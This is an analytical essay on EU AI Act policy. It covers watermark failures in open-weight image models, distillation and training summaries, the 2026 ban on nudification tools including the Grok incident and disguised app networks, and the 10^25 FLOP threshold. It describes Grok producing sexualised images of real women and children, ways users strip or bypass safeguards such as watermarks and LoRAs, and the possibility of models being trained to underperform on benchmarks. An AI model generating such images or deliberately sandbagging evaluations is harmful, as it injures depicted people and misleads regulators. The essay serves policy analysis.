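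Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models are behind many image generators, had both used a public watermarking library with some of their models. But in the 2025 survey, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark in the output of any of the five popular models they ran directly on Hugging Face's model pages. All five were versions of the two companies' Stable Diffusion or Flux models. Nobody had to attack the watermark, because whoever set up the models had not switched it on or had used a version without it.

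Training a mark into the weights, as the first draft of the Code suggested, would at least deal with such neglect, because the mark would be part of how the model generates images or text and a user would have to make an effort to remove it. But a person with the weights can also retrain the model, which may remove the mark.

Article 50 can still work when a company builds a public app on a downloaded model. As the app's provider, the company controls the software around the model and can add both layers. But the company has to know about the duty, and an authority has to be able to find the company, which may be difficult. Only 3 of the 40 image generators that the 2025 survey took from search results and the app store had a provider in an EU country.

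Marks therefore help mainly with content from people who are not trying to hide its origin. That is probably most AI-generated content, and a platform that can label it automatically spares its users a good deal of confusion. Marks can also help investigators trace content. If a fake recording carries a company's watermark, investigators know which company to ask, and the company may have records of the account that made it. The watermark in the published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about the user, so it can identify only the company. If the content was made with a downloaded model, there may be no company to ask and no account. A missing mark does not show that a picture is genuine.

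None of this affects who holds a model. Even if every copy of an open-weight image generator marked every picture perfectly, people could still download and share the copies. Article 50 allows any system whose output is properly marked, unlike the ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes, which forbids some systems altogether.

### How distillation turns output into a new model

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to improve a weaker one, the student. The developer first collects questions in the areas where the student should improve, such as programming or mathematics. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning written out. The developer then throws away bad answers, which is easy in mathematics because a program can check the result. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the questions and remaining answers.

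In this last step, the training program computes the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to raise these probabilities. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t and p is the student's probability for that token. After enough examples, the student tends to approach new questions as the teacher would.

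An open-weight model is a particularly convenient teacher because anyone who has its weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible token, which is more informative than the text alone. A customer who pays for answers normally sees only the text.

The clearest evidence of what distillation can do comes from developers who used it openly. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, and published the results. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's answers, and that version solved 47%, so distillation worked much better for a small model than trial and error alone.

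A small amount of output can be enough to improve another model. Also in January 2025, a group that included Stanford researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it think for longer. The Qwen model was already capable, so the examples probably brought out abilities it partly had, and a weak model would need far more examples.

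These experiments help in judging the accusations that Anthropic published in 2026 against MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which is far fewer than the 13 million it attributes to MiniMax but 150 times the number of examples in the Stanford group's experiment. Not every exchange is necessarily a useful training example, but the comparison suggests that a limit on requests per customer would have to be so low to prevent distillation that it would hinder ordinary business customers.

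### What EU law asks about training on AI output

The AI Act does not prohibit distillation. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers by contract to use their models' output to build competing models, but these contracts are hard to enforce against a buyer who hides behind a reseller. Providers of systemic-risk models must protect them against theft, but it is doubtful that this duty covers a customer who pays for millions of answers, since the customer does not break into any system.

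The most relevant duty falls on the developer of the student. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Lawmakers mainly had copyright holders in mind, but the template that the Commission issued in July 2025 also covers synthetic (AI-generated) data. The provider must state whether it trained the model on such data and name the models on the market that produced it. A company that had trained on Claude's answers would have to name Claude. The computation used to produce synthetic data can also count towards the threshold for systemic risk.

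The summary is especially important for open-source models. Osborne explains that their providers don't have to write the technical documentation that other providers keep for the authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. The summary may therefore be the only account of training that the law requires for many distilled models with public weights.

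The summary has limits as a control on spread. The provider writes it, and a provider that obtained the data through fraudulent accounts has good reason to be vague. It also comes with the release of the model, when the student model has already learned from the teacher. DeepSeek's original R1 was on the market before August 2025, so its summary is not due until 2 August 2027, two and a half years after the release. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check a summary against other evidence. Wilson Sonsini lists the Office's powers, which include demanding documents and obtaining access to a model for evaluation.

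Watermarks could supply some of that evidence. Researchers at Meta reported in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same words. They could detect this preference with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Anthropic now watermarks the text of all its new models, so it might be able to test a rival's published model for traces of Claude. However, the Meta team worked with fairly small models and mostly with a cruder kind of watermark. A distiller could also probably weaken the trace by rewriting Claude's answers before training on them.

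Only the holder of the secret key can test for the trace in this way, and that would be the company making the accusation. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no accredited body yet exists to audit how companies manage these keys or calibrate their detectors. The AI Office would have to rely on the accuser's measurements or persuade the accuser to hand over the key.

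## The December 2026 ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Of the Act's rules on uses, this ban probably has the best chance of stopping people from getting a tool, because the harm is obvious, almost nobody defends the tools in public, and the ban carries the Act's highest fines. If this ban fails, a similar rule against hacking or phishing tools would probably fail too.

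### What the ban forbids

The European Union used the Omnibus to add the ban to Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented to the material's creation. A separate point covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, with exceptions for purposes such as police work and safety testing.

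The rule on adults does not apply to cartoons, physically impossible bodies or pictures in which the intimate parts stay covered. Brightening an existing nude photograph is also outside the ban, because it exposes nothing new.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make the banned material. A provider can also break it by offering a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban by using any system, even a lawful one, to make the material. The ban does not cover accidental results, and an advertising agency that uses a poorly safeguarded generator for ordinary pictures does not break the ban.

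Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small firms, the cap is again the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, although authorities can also order it to withdraw the system.

### How a general image generator stays lawful

The Omnibus lets providers choose their safeguards but gives examples. A provider can remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and generated images, and look for accounts that abuse the service. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must guard against foreseeable workarounds, such as rewording a refused request, and correct weaknesses discovered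 later. A tool intended for sexual images of real people can be lawful if it reliably collects and records their consent.

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can do all of this. For a generator released for download, the Omnibus requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. Users who download a generator can switch off most of the listed safeguards, as they can marking software. However, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse change the model's weights. The ban therefore gives publishers of free image generators a reason to remove nude pictures from the training data before release, which is its most direct influence on what a downloadable model can do.

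That influence is limited, because the ban applies to systems, and the Omnibus states that it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The meaning of "significant technical modification" is also debatable. Suppose a generator cannot produce nudes until the user adds a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that teaches a model a new subject or style. Training a LoRA takes some skill, but loading a finished one can take a few clicks. If loading it counts as a significant modification, the generator's provider is not responsible for the result, and users can get around the safeguard very easily.

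The Commission could settle this in its guidelines. It published a draft on 2 December, and The Brussels Times (2026) reports that anyone can comment until 8 January 2027.

### Grok and the investigation of X

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not include this ban. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025. Parliament called for action against nudification apps that same month. Six weeks later, the problem drew wide attention because of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers inside the social network X.

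According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge in sexualised Grok images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The Decoder cites a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images in eleven days. That estimate is approximate because it comes from a sample, and it counts a broader category of images than the ban covers. Article 5 does not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she never agreed to it, so the ban would not have stopped all the images that prompted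 the ban.

In March 2026, the Council and Parliament each added a ban to their versions of the Omnibus, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, links to the Grok scandal. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped design the ban, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he thought the Commission lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. He preferred banning the technology to reprimanding platforms. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and the ban applies from December, eleven months after the scandal, which is very fast for EU legislation.

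The Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks that Grok created on the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before introducing Grok functions that critically changed those risks. The reporting duty applies before release, which is unusual for a law about platforms. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry into X, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

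The Commission's investigation was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of existing rules. None of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. According to Vergnolle, Grok later produced at least 23,000 such images.

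Vergnolle is right that the DSA already covered Grok, but the Commission enforces it slowly. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in an earlier case on matters such as advertising transparency. The DSA's duties to assess risks also apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they would not bind a small nudification website. In principle, the ban closes this gap by making the provider responsible, whatever its size.

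The two laws also depend on each other. The AI Office enforces the ban against xAI, but under the Omnibus the first step in examining a system embedded in a very large platform is the platform's own DSA risk assessment. X's reports contained no such assessment for Grok. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, and a large company with an EU business to protect has strong reasons to respond. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

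### How people find the tools and pay for them

Nudification is already a sizeable business. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store (Arora, 2026, *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores*). Some removed clothing from photographs, and others put a person's face on an explicit image. The group estimated that the apps had over 700 million downloads and about $117 million in revenue, from which Apple and Google take a commission. Both totals include harmless uses of the apps. The revenue averages a little over $1 million per listing, so a small operator could probably pay a fine of €70,000, but an order to withdraw the app would do it more harm.

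Those apps were easy to find with a search. Later in 2026, Wired published research by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, on a network of apps that hid their purpose. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes one called Viefur, which appeared to dress pets in human clothes. Apps in the network could show different content depending on the user's location, language and device. One trigger seems to have been installing the app after tapping an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram. The app then loaded a hidden web page where the user could upload a photograph, choose an explicit template and buy credits through Apple's or Google's payment system. Users who found the same app by browsing the store saw the harmless version.

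AI Forensics linked 444 apps to the network, along with more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2026, according to Tamindir's *Apple ve Google'ı Kandıran Deepfake Uygulama Ağı Ortaya Çıktı*. In September, 27 of the apps were available on Google Play and 21 in the App Store. The Google Play apps had over 352,000 downloads, and 20 of them were rated for ages three and over.

Websites reach more people than these disguised apps did. The news site 444 reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, mapped 181 nudification sites and counted an average of over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2025, CBS News found tools that charged between $20 and $80 for advanced features. It also found hundreds of ads for such tools on Meta's platforms, and some of the ads led to Apple's app store.

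The DSA requires Meta to disclose to European users who paid for an advertisement. *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown*, by American Sunlight researchers who had found more than 4,000 further nudification advertisements, reports that buyers could enter "AB" or "111" as their business name. Meta displayed accurate company details for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan. Information identifying some operators therefore existed, but European regulators could not find it in Meta's public records.

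Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Their paper, *Targeted and Ignored*, reports that 50 members, 46 of them women, were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudification tool next to the politician's portrait or biography. A gateway site does not have to generate images itself, so its owner may be neither a provider nor a deployer under the ban.

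### Enforcement through stores and search engines

National authorities enforce the ban against most nudification apps, while the AI Office handles systems such as Grok. Victims and organisations can complain to these bodies or go to court. But many operators are hard to find, so on the first day of the ban the Commission turned to companies it could easily reach, sending requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta.

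The Brussels Times reports that the Commission asked these companies how they prevent the spread of nudification apps and stop users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. It also asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women. The Commission believes app stores are often the main route to these apps and search engines are another, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian report of its announcement. Such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine, but it does not mean the company has broken the law.

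The Commission had already asked Apple and Google in October 2025 how they kept children from downloading nudification apps, according to The Standard's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children*. Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project still found 102 listings for such apps in their stores. After the group identified the apps to the companies, Apple removed 28 and Google suspended several. Apple later restored two after their developers changed them.

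The disguised network shows why a store has difficulty finding such apps by itself. Apple said that the apps obeyed its rules during review, and that their developers then changed the website that the apps loaded their content from. Apple had suspended tens of thousands of apps for similar tricks within a year, and it tightened its review rules in October 2026. A reviewer would have to open each app repeatedly, from different countries and through different advertisements, to catch such a change. Regulators can reasonably ask this of two of the richest companies in the world, but the operators can keep inventing new ways to trigger the change.

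### An app with an anonymous operator

Somebody outside the EU could download an open-weight image model, add a LoRA trained to undress people in images, and put both on a rented server. They could then build a website and a phone app, advertise them on Instagram under a false name, and sell credits to users in the EU.

The operator is clearly a provider under the Act and has broken the ban, regardless of its location or the Act's open-source exemption. However, an authority needs a name and address to collect a fine. Wired traced the disguised apps to KeLing Technology, a company registered in Hong Kong, which did not answer Wired's questions. Meta told Wired that it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025. After Wired shared its findings, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages, but Tamindir reports that similar advertisements kept appearing.

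Regulators have had more success with operators they could identify. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British company behind three widely used services withdrew them from Australia after an official warning. The services had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom fined the operator of the website Undress.cc £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, after the operator had blocked British visitors. Both companies could still operate in other countries.

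Apple and Google can remove the imagined operator's phone app within days, without knowing who the operator is. This cuts off the payments that go through their stores. But the image model runs on the operator's server, so the website still works, and the operator can submit another app under a new name. At one point, the network that AI Forensics studied was registering about 30 new app websites a week.

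Google Search can remove the website from its results, which would probably keep many casual users away, but people who have the address can still visit it. Shultz and colleagues found that, for 26 members of Parliament, Google still listed pages on domains that were no longer available, for example because authorities had seized them. The researchers want search engines to delete all results for a seized domain automatically. EU market-surveillance law also allows authorities, as a last resort, to require that access to a website be restricted, but the operator can move to a new domain.

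If the website takes card payments, a payment firm can make the business much less profitable by refusing to serve it. Article 5 does not require the firm to refuse, because it neither provides nor uses the AI system. Shultz and colleagues propose a legal duty for payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. This seems one of the more promising ideas for commercial tools, since a new domain costs a few euros but a new payment account usually requires some proof of identity. It would not affect tools that people share for free.

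It is less clear whether the ban covers the website from which the operator downloaded the model. The original model may have many lawful uses, and a file of weights is not a system. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, considers it doubtful that the ban covers people who distribute only weights. The LoRA has a much clearer purpose, but it is also just a file of weights. Websites can still respond to pressure when they have no clear duty to act. Hugging Face reportedly changed its terms of service after Australia's online safety regulator warned it about models that people used to make sexual images of children. Deleting the LoRA would stop new downloads from that website, but the operator already has a copy.

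The app's users are mostly private individuals. Alexandersson and The Journal both describe the ban as covering them, but Article 5 prohibits use only by a deployer, and a private person is not a deployer. A teenager who uses the app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore outside the ban, although other laws may apply. EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* explains that a 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to make such deepfakes a crime by June 2027. The directive's offence requires that the person also make the picture public, so countries can leave private creation unpunished. EU law on child sexual abuse material is stricter and already requires countries to punish its production.

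If all of these companies and authorities do what they can, the app will disappear from the stores and the website from Google's results, and the card payments will stop. This would be a success, because most people who use such tools want something quick and easy, and many would give up. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who led work on the Omnibus, told The Journal that the EU was now "stopping it at source". But the operator would still have the model, the LoRA and the software, and could open another website with them. Anyone else who has the files can run them on a home computer with a good graphics card, without an app store, payment account or advertisement. The police may learn about the pictures only if somebody shares them.

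## The 10^25 FLOP threshold

Unlike the ban on nudification tools, the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models fall directly on the model's developer, and the first of them can apply before the model exists. Whether a developer has these duties depends mainly on how much computation it uses to train the model. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

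### How a model enters the top tier

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

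The test is relative, so the required level will change as models improve, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the law. A model that ranked among the best in 2024 might therefore no longer meet the definition in 2026, even though it would be just as useful to a hacker.

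Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute before the main run starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that developers are usually sure of this total one to three weeks before that run. No finished model exists to test at that point, so the notice mainly gives the Commission advance warning. The developer doesn't need permission to train or publish the model.

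The guidelines also set a lower threshold for whether a model is general-purpose at all. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce pictures or video from a written request. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups.

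The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be.

### Contesting the presumption and designating smaller models

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most obvious argument is that the model is weaker than its training compute suggests. The provider would support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

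Under the guidelines, a provider cannot leave the top tier by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because users can remove many of their safeguards.

Lawyers may still argue over what a provider has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk as the Act separately defines it, which involves a significant effect on the EU market through wide use or through harm to matters such as health or security. On this reading, a provider could admit that its model is among the most capable and still dispute the risk. The guidelines leave some room for this argument, but they also state that models with high-impact capabilities typically present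 systemic risks.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (another word for weights), the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. Another criterion is the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption works better for rented models than for downloadable ones, because people can download a file without registering with its developer. The provider of a designated model has the extra duties from the day the Commission informs it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

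*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes using this power on ESM3, a biological model that generates proteins. Training it took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The power matters because a specialised model could be dangerous at a scale that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose. ESM3 doesn't fit the usual indicator, which covers models that generate language, pictures or video, and the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

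### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers. N is the number of parameters that the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training. For each token, the model multiplies by each of these parameters and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore:

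C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared this with a more detailed calculation that allows for longer texts, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot, the model uses about 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold.

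The table applies the same formula to these two models and two others, using their developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
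| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they reach. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips ran at half their maximum speed, the total was about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips usually reach 20% to 60% of their maximum speed, and even at 60% the total would be less than half the threshold.

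Erben and colleagues could use both methods for 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose a method and asks them to be accurate to within 30%. These errors matter for a model near the threshold, but they hardly matter for Kimi K2 or Llama 3.1 405B.

Chinese developers have since increased the compute they use for training. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026. Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so the strongest downloadable models are now probably close to the EU's threshold or above it.

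The "A95B" in the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B means that it has 95 billion active parameters. A model of that size crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold after training on about 17.5 trillion tokens, and the Commission's guidelines mention far smaller models that developers trained on 36 trillion.

### What providers have to count

Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including the main training run and their own fine-tuning. If a provider merges several models, it must add up the computation behind all of them. Evaluations don't count, and neither do failed experiments whose results the provider discards, even if its staff learned something from them.

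The computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards the threshold if the data is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other data on the internet. Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data, since it resembles an ordinary dataset and the computation used to generate it is hard to trace. But they acknowledged that a recital of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

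In distillation, the student's developer does not count the computation used to train the teacher. The developer counts only the much smaller amount used to generate the teacher's answers, and only if that data is private. Suppose a developer collects 13 million answers, the scale of the campaign that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so at 2,000 tokens per answer this takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of the threshold. Even if the answers were several times longer, they would barely change the student's total.

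The exemption is understandable, because a developer usually can't find out how much compute went into someone else's closed model. It would also be odd to treat a small student model as if it had taken as much compute to train as its teacher. Still, the training compute that providers report indicates almost nothing about what a model has learned from another.

### The case for counting compute

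*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, though it does not claim that compute measures danger precisely. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally predicted text better.

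Compute is useful for controlling the spread of models mainly because developers can estimate it before training and know it before release. A regulator can test a model's abilities only once a working version exists, and by then the company may have announced a launch date. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so even a few months' warning is valuable.

The cost of compute also keeps small developers out of the top tier. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, not counting salaries or experiments. A company running 10,000 H100 chips at half their maximum speed would need about 23 days. Few volunteer groups or universities have such resources. But the price of computation falls by about a quarter each year, so the same amount might cost around $4 million by 2026, and a fixed threshold gradually covers less wealthy developers.

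Other measures have their own problems. The total cost of a model depends on which salaries and failed experiments one includes. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but results vary with how testers phrase the questions, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly. Compute is harder to disguise because using much less of it usually produces a weaker model. Regulators still depend on honest reporting, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking the figures.

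### Where compute is a poor guide to ability

Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. By the usual estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the world's leading model in March 2023, but it would be far behind the Chinese models that reached a similar amount of compute in 2026. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable.

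Erben and colleagues reply that developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better large models, not to save money, so the largest training runs still tend to produce new abilities first. They think a threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a smaller one if necessary. They advise against lowering the threshold as smaller models gain the same abilities, except as a last resort, because it would then cover many older models.

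This is a good reply if the aim is to examine new abilities when they first appear, but a much weaker one if the aim is to limit their spread. An ability that needs 10^26 FLOP this year may need less than 10^25 a few years later, and a developer could then publish a model that has it but falls below the threshold. The Commission would have learned about the ability from the earlier model, but the threshold would not alert it to the later one.

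Distillation makes this problem worse. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after training on synthetic data. The additional training took about 2% of the original compute. They reply that small models appear to lack the flexibility of large ones across different fields. This is somewhat reassuring about general ability, but a criminal may need help with only one task.

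Models can also gain ability after training by doing more computation for each answer, such as writing out a longer chain of reasoning or producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares compute thresholds in different laws, finds that none of these laws attaches any duty to run-time computation. It cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists heavy run-time computation among four ways to reach leading abilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model.

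Erben and colleagues treat run-time computation as the responsibility of the people who use the model, so they would count it towards a threshold for developers only when it forms part of training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 500 times as much computation as training on that move, and they would count both. This division of responsibility seems fair, but it leaves a gap for downloadable models. A user with enough chips can run a published model with more computation than its developer ever tested, and has nobody to notify. Developers could at least test their models with generous amounts of run-time computation before release.

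Another difficulty is that training compute, even when counted correctly, probably understates the capability of mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2. ChinaTalk argues that this happens because these models store many more parameters than they use for any one token. The problem matters especially for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and often choose such designs.

Total parameters would be a poor replacement for the compute threshold, although the Commission may already consider them when it designates a model. A developer can choose the number of parameters fairly freely and could stay just below any limit. The number of parameters also doesn't measure how long the developer trained the model. A threshold that combined parameters and training compute would be harder to avoid than one based on either alone.

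CERRE (2025), the think tank that published the paper by Meyers and colleagues, objects more generally that one-dimensional thresholds make the Act less technologically neutral. Erben and colleagues partly agree, because a threshold rewards methods that save computation and may discourage promising ones that need a lot of it. But developers already have an enormous financial reason to save computation, so the law's additional effect is probably small.

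Most of these replies depend on the Commission's willingness to designate models below the threshold. Its power to do so is broad enough to cover an efficient, distilled or sparse model. However, someone has to notice the model first, and providers have no duty to announce a model below the threshold in advance. If the model is downloadable, the Commission may learn how capable it is at the same time as everyone else.

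### The dispute over raising the line

Lawmakers probably chose 10^25 FLOP to cover the most advanced models of 2023, and for a while it covered very few. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to be much use for planning. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. All these numbers are rough because many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data.

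The Commission can change the threshold and, according to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, should do so as technology changes. It would do this through a delegated act, which amends details of a law and takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way.

To prepare for such decisions, the JRC recruited 15 outside experts, whose work led to six studies. The European Commission (2025) announced the studies in October 2025. They present the experts' opinions, not the Commission's position.

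In their study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that the 10^25 threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should focus on the newest models. They also considered a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep up with the industry, but it would make planning harder for developers, and a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

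Raising the threshold once, even to 10^26 FLOP, would not settle the dispute for long. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth.

Another study in the collection, from the Joint Research Centre, proposes measuring ability directly. Its statistical method combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a few overall measures, which could show whether the model is among the most advanced. This would work for distilled and sparse models too. The AI Office could download open-weight models and run the tests itself, but usually only after publication. Benchmarks would therefore usefully supplement the compute threshold but couldn't provide the same early warning.

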